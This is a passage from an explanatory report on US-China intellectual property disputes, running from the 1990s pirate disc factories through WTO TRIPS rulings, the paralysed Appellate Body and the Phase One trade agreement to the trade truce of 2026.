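Much of the dispute after 1992 was about compact discs. The USTR counted 26 Chinese factories that made 75 million pirate discs a year and exported about 70 million of them. The exports worried American companies most, because the discs took sales in other countries as well as in China. According to Carlin, local governments in the south owned or had ties to many of the factories, and they increasingly ignored orders from Beijing.

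The February 1995 settlement consisted of an exchange of letters and a long enforcement plan (*People's Republic Of China Intellectual Property Rights Memorandum Of Understanding*, 1995). China set up a central body to direct enforcement and ordered at least 22 provinces and other regions to create their own. Task forces of copyright officials, police and customs officers could search premises, seize goods and destroy equipment. Every disc would carry a code identifying its source. The two governments would exchange enforcement statistics every three months at first, and the United States would train Chinese customs officers.

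Accounts differ on how many factories China had closed by then. Yu gives the number as 29, but the Chinese trade minister put it at seven in a letter. According to Carlin, 29 was the number Washington wanted China to act against, so Yu probably confused that target with the number closed.

The plan did not stop the exports. China raided shops and destroyed millions of discs, but in April 1996 the USTR counted about 34 factories producing for export, more than before the agreement, and judged that exports were at least as high.

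China then acted quickly. By 17 June it had closed 15 factories, 12 of them in Guangdong province, with a capacity of 30 to 50 million discs a year. It had also shut six wholesale disc markets and more than 5,000 small cinemas that showed pirated films. These figures come from the American summary of the third settlement, *People's Republic Of China Implementation Of The 1995 Intellectual Property Rights Agreement* (1996).

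According to the summary, China also banned new disc plants and the import of presses without express approval, and it placed inspectors in every plant on every shift, rotating them every three months. Before a plant could press a foreign title, officials had to check the licence with the relevant American trade association. The USTR asked the ambassadors of Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden to help stop illegal shipments of presses.

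American officials visited Guangdong that month, and the USTR reported that it had verified the 15 closures. Yu points out that the accord gave Americans no right to inspect later closures. They would have to trust local officials, who might have an interest in protecting the factories.

The closures continued all the same, and by April 1997 the USTR had counted nine more factories and 28 other illegal production sites closed. In 2000 it reported that China had "virtually shut down" the illegal production and export of music discs, video discs and CD-ROMs. This judgement carries some weight because the USTR had spent years accusing China of failing to stop piracy, although the Clinton administration was also asking Congress that year to approve permanent normal trade relations with China.

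Piracy inside China hardly fell. By 2000 the country was importing pirate discs from places such as Hong Kong and Taiwan, so some production may have moved. The American video-game industry estimated that 95 percent of the games sold in China were pirated.

### What the loss figures are worth

In December 1994 US officials said that Chinese piracy cost American companies $800 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Threatens China With Trade Sanctions* (1994). Five weeks later, USTR's *Determination of Action Concerning the People's Republic of China* (1995) gave a figure of at least $1.08 billion, which included sales lost to Chinese import barriers. The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of American copyright industries, estimated losses of more than $2.3 billion for 1995 in *USTR Again Names China as a Priority Foreign Country Under Special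 301* (1996). If these figures were comparable, losses would have more than doubled in the year China signed its most detailed enforcement agreement.

IIPA's loss estimates for different years are probably not comparable. Its total fell from $2.6 billion in 1998 to $1.7 billion in 1999, even though its estimated piracy rate for recorded music rose from 56 to 90 percent. The video-game association put its members' losses at $1.3 billion a year. If that figure and IIPA's 1999 total were both right, the film, music, book and business software industries together lost only about $400 million.

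The associations that estimated lost sales were also asking for sanctions. They had to guess how many people would have paid full price if no pirate copy had been available, and most people in China earned far too little to do so. Chinese import quotas also kept out many American films and recordings, so some of the sales counted as lost could not have happened even without piracy.

The loss estimates still mattered in practice, because the USTR set the value of the goods it would tax in 1995 to match its estimate of the damage. Factory counts are better evidence because a disc plant is large and fixed in place, so officials can visit it, although these counts also came from the USTR.

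### Why the laws changed faster than the copying

Yu blames the American reliance on threats. Each time, Washington threatened sanctions, Beijing threatened sanctions of similar size, and the two signed an agreement just before the deadline. Protection improved for a few months, then slipped once foreign attention moved elsewhere, and American companies began to complain again. Yu argues that Chinese officials learned from the repeated threats how to resist them, and that the threats made copyright reform look like submission to foreigners.

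The record from 1992 to 1996 fits this well. Beijing also had reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its threats. President Clinton dropped his human rights conditions on China's trade status in May 1994. Yu also cites reports that the administration lost interest in pressing China over copyright in 1998, as a presidential visit to China approached.

The years after 1996 fit less well. The third agreement was the least ambitious on paper, since it mostly restated the second, yet export piracy fell and stayed low for the rest of the decade. Threats seem to have worked better when Washington made narrow demands that were easy to check, such as closing a particular factory, than when it asked for better enforcement across the whole country.

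According to AsiaMedia's *The Intellectual Property Conundrum in China* (2005), a review of *The Politics of Piracy* by the political scientist Andrew Mertha, the book argues that foreign pressure could make Beijing pass laws, but that enforcement belonged to local officials and competing agencies with other priorities. An official in Guangdong who closed a disc plant might be closing a business that his own government owned.

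Mertha's best evidence is the difference between trademarks and copyright. Foreign governments pressed China on both, but trademarks were generally better protected. Two agencies with offices in counties and even townships enforced them. Foreign companies also hired investigators to find counterfeiters and paid local agencies for their help. Copyright officials had much less local reach, and foreign companies worked with them less. The 1996 campaign also supports his argument, because the Ministry of Public Security joined it and added tens of thousands of officers.

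The same campaign is a problem for Mertha's argument, because Beijing got 15 factories closed within about seven weeks when it wanted to. James Paradise, who reviewed Mertha's book, complains that it excuses the national government. A likely answer is that Beijing could force local governments to give up a few dozen large plants for a short time, but could not make them police every market stall for years.

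Alford's *To Steal a Book Is an Elegant Offense* (1995) gives a deeper reason for weak enforcement. He argues that a foreign state cannot use threats to establish copyright in a country where few people want it and the courts and other institutions that support it are missing. The 1992 memorandum is good evidence for this, because China changed its law on an American timetable and gave foreigners rights that its own authors did not always have. The 1984 patent law also gave most inventions made at work to the employer, so few individuals had rights to defend.

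Alford's argument explains why people kept buying pirated discs better than it explains the gap between trademarks and copyright, since both kinds of law came from abroad. He may also understate how much China wanted some of these laws, because it passed the trademark and patent laws before the United States began to complain.

Others expect a country to observe copyright once its own companies have rights to protect, as Khan argued the United States did in 1891. Paradise likewise writes that China would protect intellectual property when it saw this as in its own interest, and that piracy hurt Chinese companies too. The usual example is the 2008 Beijing Olympics, in which the Chinese state had an obvious stake. In *From Pirates to Partners (Episode II)*, Yu discusses the authorities' heightened effort to protect the Games' trademarks.

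But that example concerns trademarks and comes more than ten years after the disc factories closed, so it cannot explain the closures. Ordinary copying had not fallen much by 2004 either, when the USTR still put infringement at 90 percent or higher for virtually every kind of intellectual property. At most, the prospect of owning valuable rights may explain a later improvement.

### Entering the World Trade Organization

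China had another reason to settle these disputes: it wanted to join the WTO. It practically needed American support to do so, and Washington used this as leverage. In December 1994 China threatened to close its market to the West if the United States kept blocking its entry, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Trade War Looms For China, US*.

China did not get into the World Trade Organization as a founding member. It then announced that it would stop carrying out a separate October 1992 agreement to lower its import barriers. It resumed the cuts after the 1995 copyright settlement, some of them five months late. Although China openly suspended this trade agreement during the copyright dispute, it stayed in Berne and the UCC throughout.

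The two governments agreed on terms for China's entry in November 1999. When Congress debated permanent normal trade with China the next year, opponents argued that its record on earlier agreements showed it could not be trusted. Supporters replied that China had generally complied when the United States watched closely and applied pressure. The case of the disc factories supports both sides, since China left them open for more than a year after promising to act and then closed them under threat.

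President Clinton signed permanent normal trade relations with China into law in October 2000, and China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001. TRIPS now bound China, and the United States could take complaints to a WTO panel. In exchange, the United States gave up its yearly review of China's tariff status, and WTO rules limited its freedom to raise tariffs unilaterally.

Special 301 continued as a yearly report. *Two Decades of TRIPS in China* (Yu, 2023) describes a four-year "honeymoon" after China's entry. The USTR put China back on the priority watch list in 2005 and has kept it there every year since, most recently in April 2026 (The National Law Review, *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report*, 2026).

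## TRIPS rulings and who obeyed them, 1995–2026

The Berne Convention obliges members to grant authors certain rights but contains few rules on how authors can enforce them. China could therefore join on schedule while its factories kept pressing pirated discs. TRIPS added duties to enforce copyright and a procedure for penalising states that broke the rules.

### What TRIPS added to Berne

TRIPS adopts Berne's rules, except those on moral rights, and adds standards for courts, customs and police. Courts must be able to order an infringer to stop, and customs officers must have the power to destroy infringing goods or keep them off the market. States must criminalise wilful copyright piracy "on a commercial scale" and publish their laws and any court decisions of general application.

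No state has ever used Berne's route to the International Court of Justice, according to Abbott's *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* (2025). Abbott explains that the companies behind TRIPS wanted a forum that could hurt a country's trade. They expected developing countries to keep their promises on intellectual property if breaking them put their farm and commodity exports at risk.

A WTO complaint begins with consultations. If these fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO member, to set up a panel, usually of three experts. The defendant can block the first request but not the second. After the panel reports, either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. The members then adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Before 1995 the losing state could block a trade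 ruling by itself.

The loser gets a "reasonable period" to change its law, and an arbitrator sets the length if the two sides disagree. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the winner has suffered, a limit American officials stressed in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the December 19, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025). If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators calculate it.

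### Music in American bars and shops

The first copyright ruling under TRIPS went against the United States, which had pushed hardest for the agreement. It concerned the Fairness in Music Licensing Act, which Congress passed in October 1998. The act let many bars, restaurants and shops play radio and television music without paying the songwriters. Small premises qualified automatically, and larger ones qualified if they met equipment limits, such as having no more than six loudspeakers.

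The EU complained to the WTO in a case known as DS160. According to USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, the panel issued its final report in June 2000. It accepted an older exemption for small businesses that used ordinary home equipment, but found that the new one broke Berne's rules on broadcasts and public performance. TRIPS allows exceptions only in "certain special cases", and the new exemption covered too many businesses to count as one. A 1999 study found that 70 percent of restaurants, 73 percent of bars and 45 percent of shops were small enough to qualify.

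The United States said it would comply. An arbitrator gave it until 27 July 2001, and the members then extended the deadline to the end of the year at the latest. Meanwhile, the two governments asked arbitrators to work out how much the exemption cost European songwriters and publishers each year. The EU said about $25.5 million, and the United States said between $446,000 and $733,000.

Much of the gap came from a disagreement over which royalties to count. According to Grossman and Mavroidis (2003), in *US – Section 110(5) Copyright Act*, the EU wanted all the royalties that small bars and restaurants would have paid if all of them had held a licence, though many had never bought one. The arbitrators counted only the royalties that businesses had been paying before the law changed.

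In their award, the WTO's *United States* (2001), the arbitrators based the calculation on what the two main American collecting societies had paid European rights holders from 1996 to 1998. About 18 percent of the societies' income came from businesses other than broadcasters and concert promoters, and the arbitrators attributed half of that to restaurants, bars and shops. They then counted only music from radio and television, which left about $1.55 million a year. They estimated that 58.5 percent of the businesses were now exempt, which put the loss at about $907,000 a year. They then updated this to $1.1 million a year.

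This method favours a state that enforced a right badly before abolishing it, because foreign authors were already earning little from that right. The same problem would arise in a country with widespread piracy, where a complainant could show what authors should have earned but not that they had earned it.

In January 2002 the EU asked for permission to retaliate by charging American copyright owners a fee when they asked European customs for help against pirated goods. The United States objected, and the two sides suspended the arbitration while they negotiated. In June 2003 they announced a temporary arrangement. The United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for music copyright holders to spend on things like anti-piracy campaigns. The payment covered three years' losses at the arbitrators' rate of $1.1 million a year. The arrangement ended in December 2004, and the United States has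 made no further payment. At that rate, European rights holders will have lost another $24 million by the end of 2026.

Congress has not changed the law, and the United States must report on its progress before each regular meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body. In April 2026 the U.S. delegate promised to "continue to confer" with the EU and Congress, in the same words as four months earlier (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). By July the United States had filed the 247th addendum to its original report. The EU's delegate thanked it and said the EU would like to settle the case as soon as possible (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026).

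The ceiling on penalties helps explain why nothing has happened. A penalty can't exceed the complaining state's yearly loss, so it will change a government's mind only when that loss is greater than the government's yearly gain from the breach. In DS160, the loss was $1.1 million, while the exemption was worth something to most of the bars and restaurants in the United States. The arbitrators left out the royalties lost by American songwriters, who were presumably the main losers but could not bring a WTO case. Congress had already accepted that larger loss at home, so another $1.1 million in European losses was unlikely to persuade it.

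The United States was almost as slow in the Havana Club case (DS176). A 1998 law limited the right of Cubans and their successors to enforce trademarks in American courts if the marks were linked to businesses that Cuba had confiscated. The EU complained because a French company sells Havana Club rum in partnership with the Cuban state. In 2002 the Appellate Body found that the law treated some foreigners worse than Americans. Congress removed the discrimination only in December 2024, by extending the restriction to claimants of every nationality, so the Cuban side gained no better claim to the name. The American status reports of April 2026 no longer include the case.

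### Copyright as a penalty

If a small country such as Antigua raises tariffs on American goods, its own shoppers pay more and American exporters lose very little. WTO rules therefore allow cross-retaliation. When a penalty in the same field as the breach would not be practicable or effective, the complaining country may withdraw a benefit in a different field.

Copyright looks ideal for retaliation. A country that suspends American copyrights gets cheaper films and software, and the cost falls on an industry with influence in Washington. In the repeated-game model, the country gets the payoff from free copying with the WTO's permission.

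In 2000 the WTO authorised Ecuador to retaliate against the EU over its banana import rules, up to about $200 million a year. Ecuador could do this partly by suspending intellectual property rights, including those of performers and record producers. It did not use the authorisation and settled with the EU in 2001.

Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on internet gambling. In 2007 arbitrators set its losses at $21 million a year, not the $3.4 billion it had claimed, and let it recover them by suspending American intellectual property rights. The WTO formally authorised this in January 2013. Antigua's government talked about a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners, but ten years later it had not opened one and was still asking for a settlement.

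Neither country was well placed to carry out the threat. American officials warned that government-approved piracy would damage the chances of a settlement, and Antigua depends heavily on American tourists. Such a scheme would also be hard to run. Copies made legally in Antigua would be pirated goods almost everywhere else, and someone would have to track the copying to keep it below $21 million a year.

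Brazil got further in 2010, in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. It prepared tariffs on American goods and published a list of intellectual property rights that it might suspend. The United States then agreed to pay for a fund to help Brazilian cotton growers until Congress revised the subsidies. Brazil's threat was more serious than Ecuador's or Antigua's because Brazil was a much larger market for American companies. It is hard to know how much the threat to copyrights and patents added to the threat of tariffs.

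### The United States against China

In April 2007 the United States took China to the WTO over copyright and trademarks (DS362). The USTR, which had judged its own complaints in the disc disputes of the 1990s, now had to convince a panel.

The most important US claim against China concerned criminal law. TRIPS requires states to punish piracy on a commercial scale, but China prosecuted copyright piracy only above certain thresholds, such as 500 copies of a DVD. The United States argued that this gave commercial pirates a safe harbour. According to *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards*, an analysis for ASIL by the trade lawyer James Mendenhall, the panel defined "commercial scale" as the size of typical commercial activity for a given product in a given market. A pirate who sells 400 discs might therefore be operating on a commercial scale in one market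 but not in another.

The United States lost this claim for lack of evidence. It had submitted press articles, industry reports and figures from police raids, many of which had turned up quantities below the thresholds. The panel said this evidence did not establish what a normal business looked like in China. But it did not find that the thresholds complied with TRIPS, so another government could try again with better data. Nobody had interpreted the phrase "commercial scale" before, so it was hard for the United States to know what data it would need.

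The second claim challenged China's denial of copyright to works whose content it prohibited, such as those that might disturb public order. The panel ruled that China could ban a book or film but still had to protect its copyright, because TRIPS incorporates Berne's requirement to protect works from other members.

The United States also won part of its claim about customs. China sometimes auctioned seized counterfeit goods after removing the fake trademark. TRIPS allows this only in exceptional cases, since a counterfeiter could buy the goods and put the trademark back on. The panel rejected the American argument that customs officers lacked the power to destroy the goods. It added that TRIPS required China to give officers that power, but did not require them to use it in any particular way.

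The WTO's members adopted the panel report on China's IP protection on 20 March 2009. USTR's *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel Report in China* (2009) announced that several parts of China's legal system broke WTO rules. IP-Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (2009) reported that the US and Chinese governments both claimed the panel had affirmed their positions.

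China complied within about a year. In 2010 it removed the sentence in its copyright law that denied protection to prohibited works, and it changed the customs rule on auctions. The owner of a banned American film could now sue a Chinese pirate, though the film still could not be sold legally.

China complied with DS362 faster than the United States complied with DS160, but it also had less to give up. Mendenhall expected compliance to require only "surgical amendments". Censorship continued, and so did the criminal thresholds, which mattered far more to American film and software companies. If the panel had ordered China to prosecute small traders across the country, local officials would probably have resisted, as they had resisted closing disc factories. DS362 is therefore good evidence that China will change the text of a law after losing a case, but much weaker evidence of whether it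 would accept a defeat that required major concessions.

### An appeal court with no judges

WTO members can adopt a ruling over the loser's objections, but they need a consensus to appoint anyone to the Appellate Body, so one government can block every appointment. The United States began doing so in 2017. As terms ended, the body fell below the three sitting members it needs to hear a case on 11 December 2019.

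American complaints about the Appellate Body predate the Trump administration. The main one is that its members invented obligations that governments had never negotiated, binding the United States to rules that Congress had not approved. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, the United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, had just proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the body's vacant seats, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

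A state that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. Members can't adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Saudi Arabia appealed in this way in 2020, after a panel ruled on its treatment of a Qatari broadcaster's rights (DS567). In February 2026 the United States did the same with a ruling on its clean energy tax credits, in a case brought by China (DS623). *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth 2026) reports that the United States blocked new appointments to the body at the same meeting.

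Negotiations to repair the dispute settlement system have stalled. Ministers agreed in 2022 to have it working fully again by 2024, but missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which follows the talks closely, reports no movement since December 2024. In July 2026 the EU's delegate said that the conditions for resuming the work were still not in place.

In 2020 the EU, China and a group of other countries set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree in advance that arbitrators will hear any appeal in a dispute between them and that both sides will accept the result. The legal basis is Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which the United States and the EU had used in 2001 to set the damages in DS160. The United States has not joined the MPIA, so either side in a dispute with it can still appeal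 to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### The EU and the Chinese court orders

China's most important test under the MPIA was a patent case that the EU brought in February 2022 (DS611), over orders Chinese courts had made against foreign patent owners. The United States had started a case over Chinese technology licensing rules in 2018 (DS542) but left it unfinished.

Mobile phones have to follow technical standards such as 4G, and makers can't do that without using certain patents, which the owners promise to license on fair terms. When owners and makers can't agree on a price, they often sue each other in several countries at once. On 27 August 2020 a court in Düsseldorf ordered Huawei to stop infringing patents owned by the company Conversant. The next day, China's Supreme People's Court forbade Conversant to enforce the German order until the Chinese case was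 over, and set a fine of one million yuan, about $140,000, for every day it disobeyed. Lawyers call this kind of order an anti-suit injunction.

Other Chinese courts went further. In September 2020 a court in Wuhan ordered another patent owner, InterDigital, to withdraw or suspend its request for an injunction against Xiaomi in India, and barred it from seeking new ones in China or anywhere else. The EU argued that five such orders amounted to a policy. China denied having such a policy and said its judges were applying ordinary law to individual cases.

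Dacheng's *EU v China*, a law firm's account of the case, describes how the panel and the arbitrators reached different conclusions. The panel found that a policy existed, because Chinese courts had collected the cases and promoted them as examples. But it read TRIPS as requiring each state to protect patents on its own territory, with no general duty to avoid undermining protection elsewhere. So it ruled against China only on transparency, for failing to publish decisions or supply them when the EU asked.

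The EU appealed under the MPIA, and on 21 July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the main finding. They held that China's policy broke the TRIPS articles on a patent owner's exclusive rights and freedom to license, read together with the general duty to give effect to the agreement. They also largely upheld the findings on transparency. Their reading of TRIPS is open to dispute. In December 2025 the United States quoted an MPIA member that had accused the arbitrators of making up new rights and obligations "out of whole cloth". The United States saw this as the same fault it had long found in the Appellate Body.

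China accepted the award. It told the WTO it had withdrawn the policy, citing a notice from the Supreme People's Court dated 23 September 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *WTO ruling favoring EU forces China to end patent lawsuit injunction policy* (2026), the notice is now accessible from outside China, after some technical problems. The European Commission said it would keep monitoring because the policy had never been written down.

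*China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), a post on the specialist blog China IPR, judges that China has complied only partially. In April 2026, ordinary searches of the court's websites did not turn up the notice, although the dispute had been partly about unpublished decisions. Official Chinese material still described the old orders with pride. The post reports no known new orders of this kind since the award. But European courts had meanwhile started issuing orders to protect their own cases from foreign interference, which gave Chinese judges some reason to keep the option of issuing orders like the old ones. The EU has also brought a follow-up case (DS632) over China's claim that its courts can set worldwide royalty rates without both parties' consent, and the WTO set up a panel in March 2026.

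An unwritten policy is harder to check than a statute. Anyone can look up the American music exemption and see that it is still law. The EU can only watch for a new Chinese order, which may not appear for years even if the policy survives, because a patent owner who fears such an order may settle first. The repeated-game model predicts that a country gains by cheating when detection takes a long time.

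DS611 still went better than the American cases. China agreed to binding appeals when it could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, and it announced a change within about two months of losing on the main point. It may have wanted to look like a defender of the WTO while the United States was attacking it, and the court orders at issue had become less useful as other countries' courts responded. Either reason would have made it easier to comply, but might not be enough in a case involving something China valued more.

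### Whether the rules can outlast the penalties

Abbott, a law professor who has written about TRIPS since the negotiations of the 1980s, thinks its rules will survive even if the WTO doesn't. He calls them a kind of "common law" of intellectual property, meaning shared expectations that governments and companies follow without a court to compel them.

Abbott's main reason is that the rules are now part of national law. A government that wanted to weaken its copyright act would have to fight the companies and authors who benefit from it, and such laws are slow to change. Trade agreements outside the WTO, such as those between the United States, Mexico and Canada and between Canada and the EU, have also copied TRIPS rules. States whose companies own valuable rights will keep defending those rights however they can. And since a state could always ignore a WTO ruling, he thinks compliance was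 largely voluntary anyway.

DS160 supports him on this last point. The United States has kept its exemption for a quarter of a century, even though it lost the case when the dispute system was fully working and the EU could have obtained permission to retaliate. The later loss of the Appellate Body made no difference to European songwriters. Berne's history also supports him, because its members extended their rules for a century without any penalties.

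But the Article 18 affair is a strong counterexample, because Congress restored the older foreign copyrights only when WTO penalties were in prospect. The threat of penalties got a powerful member to follow a rule it disliked, though Berne's text was never in danger. Abbott's argument is mostly about the text. He mentions that WTO members submitted 125 notifications under TRIPS in 2024, including 116 about laws and regulations, which is good evidence that governments still take part in the system but not that foreign authors get paid.

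China's conduct in DS611 can't settle the question either. China changed its position after the Appellate Body had collapsed, but the substitute system still issued binding rulings and ultimately allowed the same retaliation. Testing Abbott's claim would require a state that kept to an expensive TRIPS rule when nobody could penalise it, and such cases are hard to spot because they produce no dispute.

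Abbott also expects that a state that wins a case might impose penalties without the WTO's permission. Penalties would then no longer be limited to the harm done, and there would be no neutral arbitrators like those who cut the EU's claim from $25.5 million to $1.1 million. The United States has already returned to deciding for itself when to impose penalties. Brazil's complaint of November 2026 is about extra American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 percent that followed two investigations under American trade law.

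New agreements are moving the same way. The trade agreement that the United States signed with Malaysia in October 2025 borrows the TRIPS definition of intellectual property, as Abbott would predict, but its intellectual property section places obligations only on Malaysia. Either side can act under its own law if it thinks the other has broken the agreement, and either can leave with 180 days' notice. These terms give a country of Malaysia's size little protection if its larger partner misjudges it or changes its mind.

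Abbott considers two developments that could upset his forecast. One is an American proposal to charge patent owners a fee on their revenue, which TRIPS hardly addresses. The other, more relevant to rivals, is that Washington might decide on national security grounds that Chinese companies can no longer hold American patents. He thinks there are strong reasons for restraint, since China could do the same to American companies, which would probably lose more, though he adds that the balance is shifting. The threat of retaliation can restrain both sides without a court.

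Abbott believes the common law of TRIPS could survive even if the United States went ahead, because Washington could persuade friendly governments that acting in the national interest was acceptable. That may be true of trade among friendly countries, but the surviving rules would not help a Chinese company that had just lost its patents. An exception that any government can claim against a rival removes protection where the two sides trust each other least.

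## US-China rivalry and intellectual property commitments, 2017–2026

In August 2017 the USTR opened an investigation of Chinese technology policy under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the older and broader law behind Special 301. The United States had already won several WTO cases against China, but the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) explains why officials wanted another route. WTO panels judge one measure at a time, while foreign companies faced pressure from many Chinese policies at once. Some American complaints about subsidies and investment limits also fell partly outside WTO rules. Officials also wanted to act before the industries in "Made in China 2025", a state plan for leadership in fields such as electric vehicles, began exporting in bulk.

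In March 2018 the U.S. Trade Representative reported that China pressed foreign companies to hand over technology in return for access to its market, imposed unfair terms on those that licensed technology to Chinese companies, backed purchases of American companies that had advanced technology, and hacked American networks to steal trade secrets. The United States took the licensing terms to the WTO and answered the rest with tariffs. Four rounds of duties eventually covered about $370 billion of Chinese goods, at rates from 7.5 to 25 percent, and China put tariffs on $110 billion of American exports.

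### The case over licensing rules

In 2017, Chinese rules on imported technology made an American company that licensed a process to a Chinese factory liable if someone sued the factory for infringing a patent by using it. The factory also owned any improvements it made to the process, even if the two companies wanted to agree otherwise. Two Chinese companies making a similar deal could negotiate both points. Under separate rules for joint ventures, a Chinese partner could keep using foreign technology after the contract ended.

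The United States challenged these rules in March 2018 (DS542), and the WTO set up a panel that November. China revised the rules in March 2019. In June, the United States asked the panel to stop work until the end of the year, and China agreed, according to the WTO's *China* (2019). Neither side pressed for a ruling after that, and the panel's authority expired on 9 June 2021. USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) explains that the United States considered the changes sufficient.

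The United States got what it wanted from the case without a judgment. It is hard to tell how much the case contributed, because three of the four rounds of tariffs were already in force and the two governments were negotiating a wider deal. Beijing could also give up the disputed rules simply by deleting them. China had usually settled or complied in earlier cases. According to *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, other members had sued China over 34 matters, of which 15 ended in agreement and 12 in China carrying out a ruling. Six were still in progress, and one had lapsed.

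China also challenged the American tariffs at the WTO (DS543), and won in September 2020. The United States had imposed the tariffs to punish China for taking intellectual property, but the panel found that they broke American trade commitments because they applied only to Chinese goods and exceeded the ceilings the United States had accepted. The United States argued that the tariffs protected public morals, since Americans regard theft and coercion as wrong. The panel found that it had not shown how taxing these particular goods served that purpose. USTR credited the tariffs with producing a trade agreement and took the ruling as proof that the WTO needed reform, while China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, thanked the panel for its objective findings. The United States then appealed to the Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear cases, so the ruling never took effect.

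### The Phase One agreement

The United States and China signed the *Economic and Trade Agreement*, usually called Phase One, on 15 January 2020. It has chapters on intellectual property and technology transfer. Regulating for Globalization, a blog on trade law, counts 36 provisions in the intellectual property chapter and notes that they mostly target China. In many of them, the United States only affirms that its existing law gives equivalent treatment.

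Phase One's most detailed rules cover trade secrets. If a company can show that a competitor had a chance to get its trade secret and is using materially the same information, the competitor has to prove that it did not steal it. The agreement also extends trade secret protection to hacking and to leaks by officials. Other provisions cover drug patents, trademarks, and counterfeit and pirated goods.

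China also promised not to require or pressure foreign companies, formally or informally, to transfer technology. It had always denied doing so, so it lost little by making the promise. The promise is also hard to check, because an official can apply pressure in a private conversation with a local manager who needs a permit and would rather not complain. In 1996, by contrast, American officials could visit a disc factory and see whether it had closed.

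Phase One's purchase commitments were very easy to check. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than at 2017 levels, with a separate target for each sector. It bought about 57 percent of the total it had promised. The pandemic accounts for part of the shortfall, and the Congressional Research Service also mentions Chinese efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. Close monitoring therefore did not guarantee compliance. The USTR did not open a formal investigation of China's performance until October 2025, almost four years after the buying period ended.

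Under Phase One, a government with a complaint raises it with officials on the other side and then with more senior ones. If they don't settle it within 90 days, the complaining government may take "proportionate" action, such as suspending one of its own obligations or raising tariffs. If the other government thinks this action was in good faith, it may not retaliate. If it thinks the action was in bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement. No neutral body decides who is right or what counts as proportionate, so nobody would correct a government that overstated its losses, the way arbitrators corrected the EU in DS160.

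Most of the tariffs also stayed in place after the signing. A tariff that applies whether or not China keeps its promises gives it no incentive to do so. Only the threat of further tariffs could provide one, and the United States was also raising and lowering tariffs for other reasons.

### Which promises became law

China amended its patent, copyright and criminal laws within a year of signing the Phase One trade agreement. The new copyright law, in force from June 2021, raised the maximum damages a court could award without proof of the owner's loss from 500,000 to 5 million yuan. The agreement was not the only cause of these changes, since Chinese officials had circulated drafts of the copyright law as early as 2012.

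In April 2026 the USTR wrote that China had "failed to implement or only partially implemented" a number of its commitments. The table lists some of the main ones, what China has done, and the American complaints in the USTR's report.

| Chinese promise in 2020 | Action since | American complaint in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settle drug patent disputes before a copy goes on sale | System began in 2021 | Opaque decisions, and no penalty for a false patent declaration |
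| Lengthen drug patents to make up for slow official approval | Rules in force since January 2024 | Narrow definition of a "new" drug and limits on what the extension covers |
| Open criminal cases over stolen trade secrets without proof of actual loss | Criminal Law amended | A court interpretation of April 2025 requires actual losses or illegal gains |
| Stop officials from leaking companies' secrets | Draft guidelines in August 2020 | Guidelines never finished |
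| Use only licensed software in government, with outside audits | No audit system that satisfies the United States | Still urging audits |

This resembles the record after 1992, when China passed the laws it had promised and the dispute shifted to enforcement. Many of the complaints come from American companies, and the USTR is again both a party to the dispute and the judge of China's compliance. But anyone can check that China has not finished the guidelines on leaks, or read what the court interpretation requires. The USTR also reported some improvements, including higher damages in some courts.

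American groups have begun to ask for proof of change beyond new laws. In September 2026 the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), a lobby group for strong patents, urged the USTR to seek verifiable changes in how Chinese courts and agencies treat Americans. Its submission, *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* (2026), objects that a Chongqing court set worldwide royalty rates for Nokia's patents in 2023 over Nokia's protests.

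### Investigation and truce

In May 2024, after a four-year review, the USTR found that the Chinese practices behind the tariffs had continued and in some cases worsened. It kept most of the tariffs and raised some to between 25 and 100 percent. In October 2025 it announced an investigation into whether China had carried out the Phase One agreement (USTR, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* points out that the announcement did not mention whether the USTR would use the agreement's own dispute procedure. The original 2017 case was also still open, and US law already provided a way to monitor China's compliance under it. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still treated a finding against China as a possibility.

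Trade politics meanwhile followed a separate timetable. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a deal at the start of November 2025, and later that month the USTR cited it in extending 178 exemptions from the technology-transfer tariffs for another year (USTR, 2025). In July 2026 the United States announced new Section 301 tariffs. Beijing condemned them but held off on retaliating (Xu, 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*). The USTR also kept tariffs from Trump's first term on about $50 billion of Chinese goods after American businesses asked it to (Law360, *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*).

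On 9 November 2026 China extended its side of the trade truce by two months. Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reports that a 24 percent tariff on American goods is suspended until 10 January 2027, while a 10 percent tariff remains. Two months is very short for a patent or copyright commitment, because companies need years of steady enforcement before they invest.

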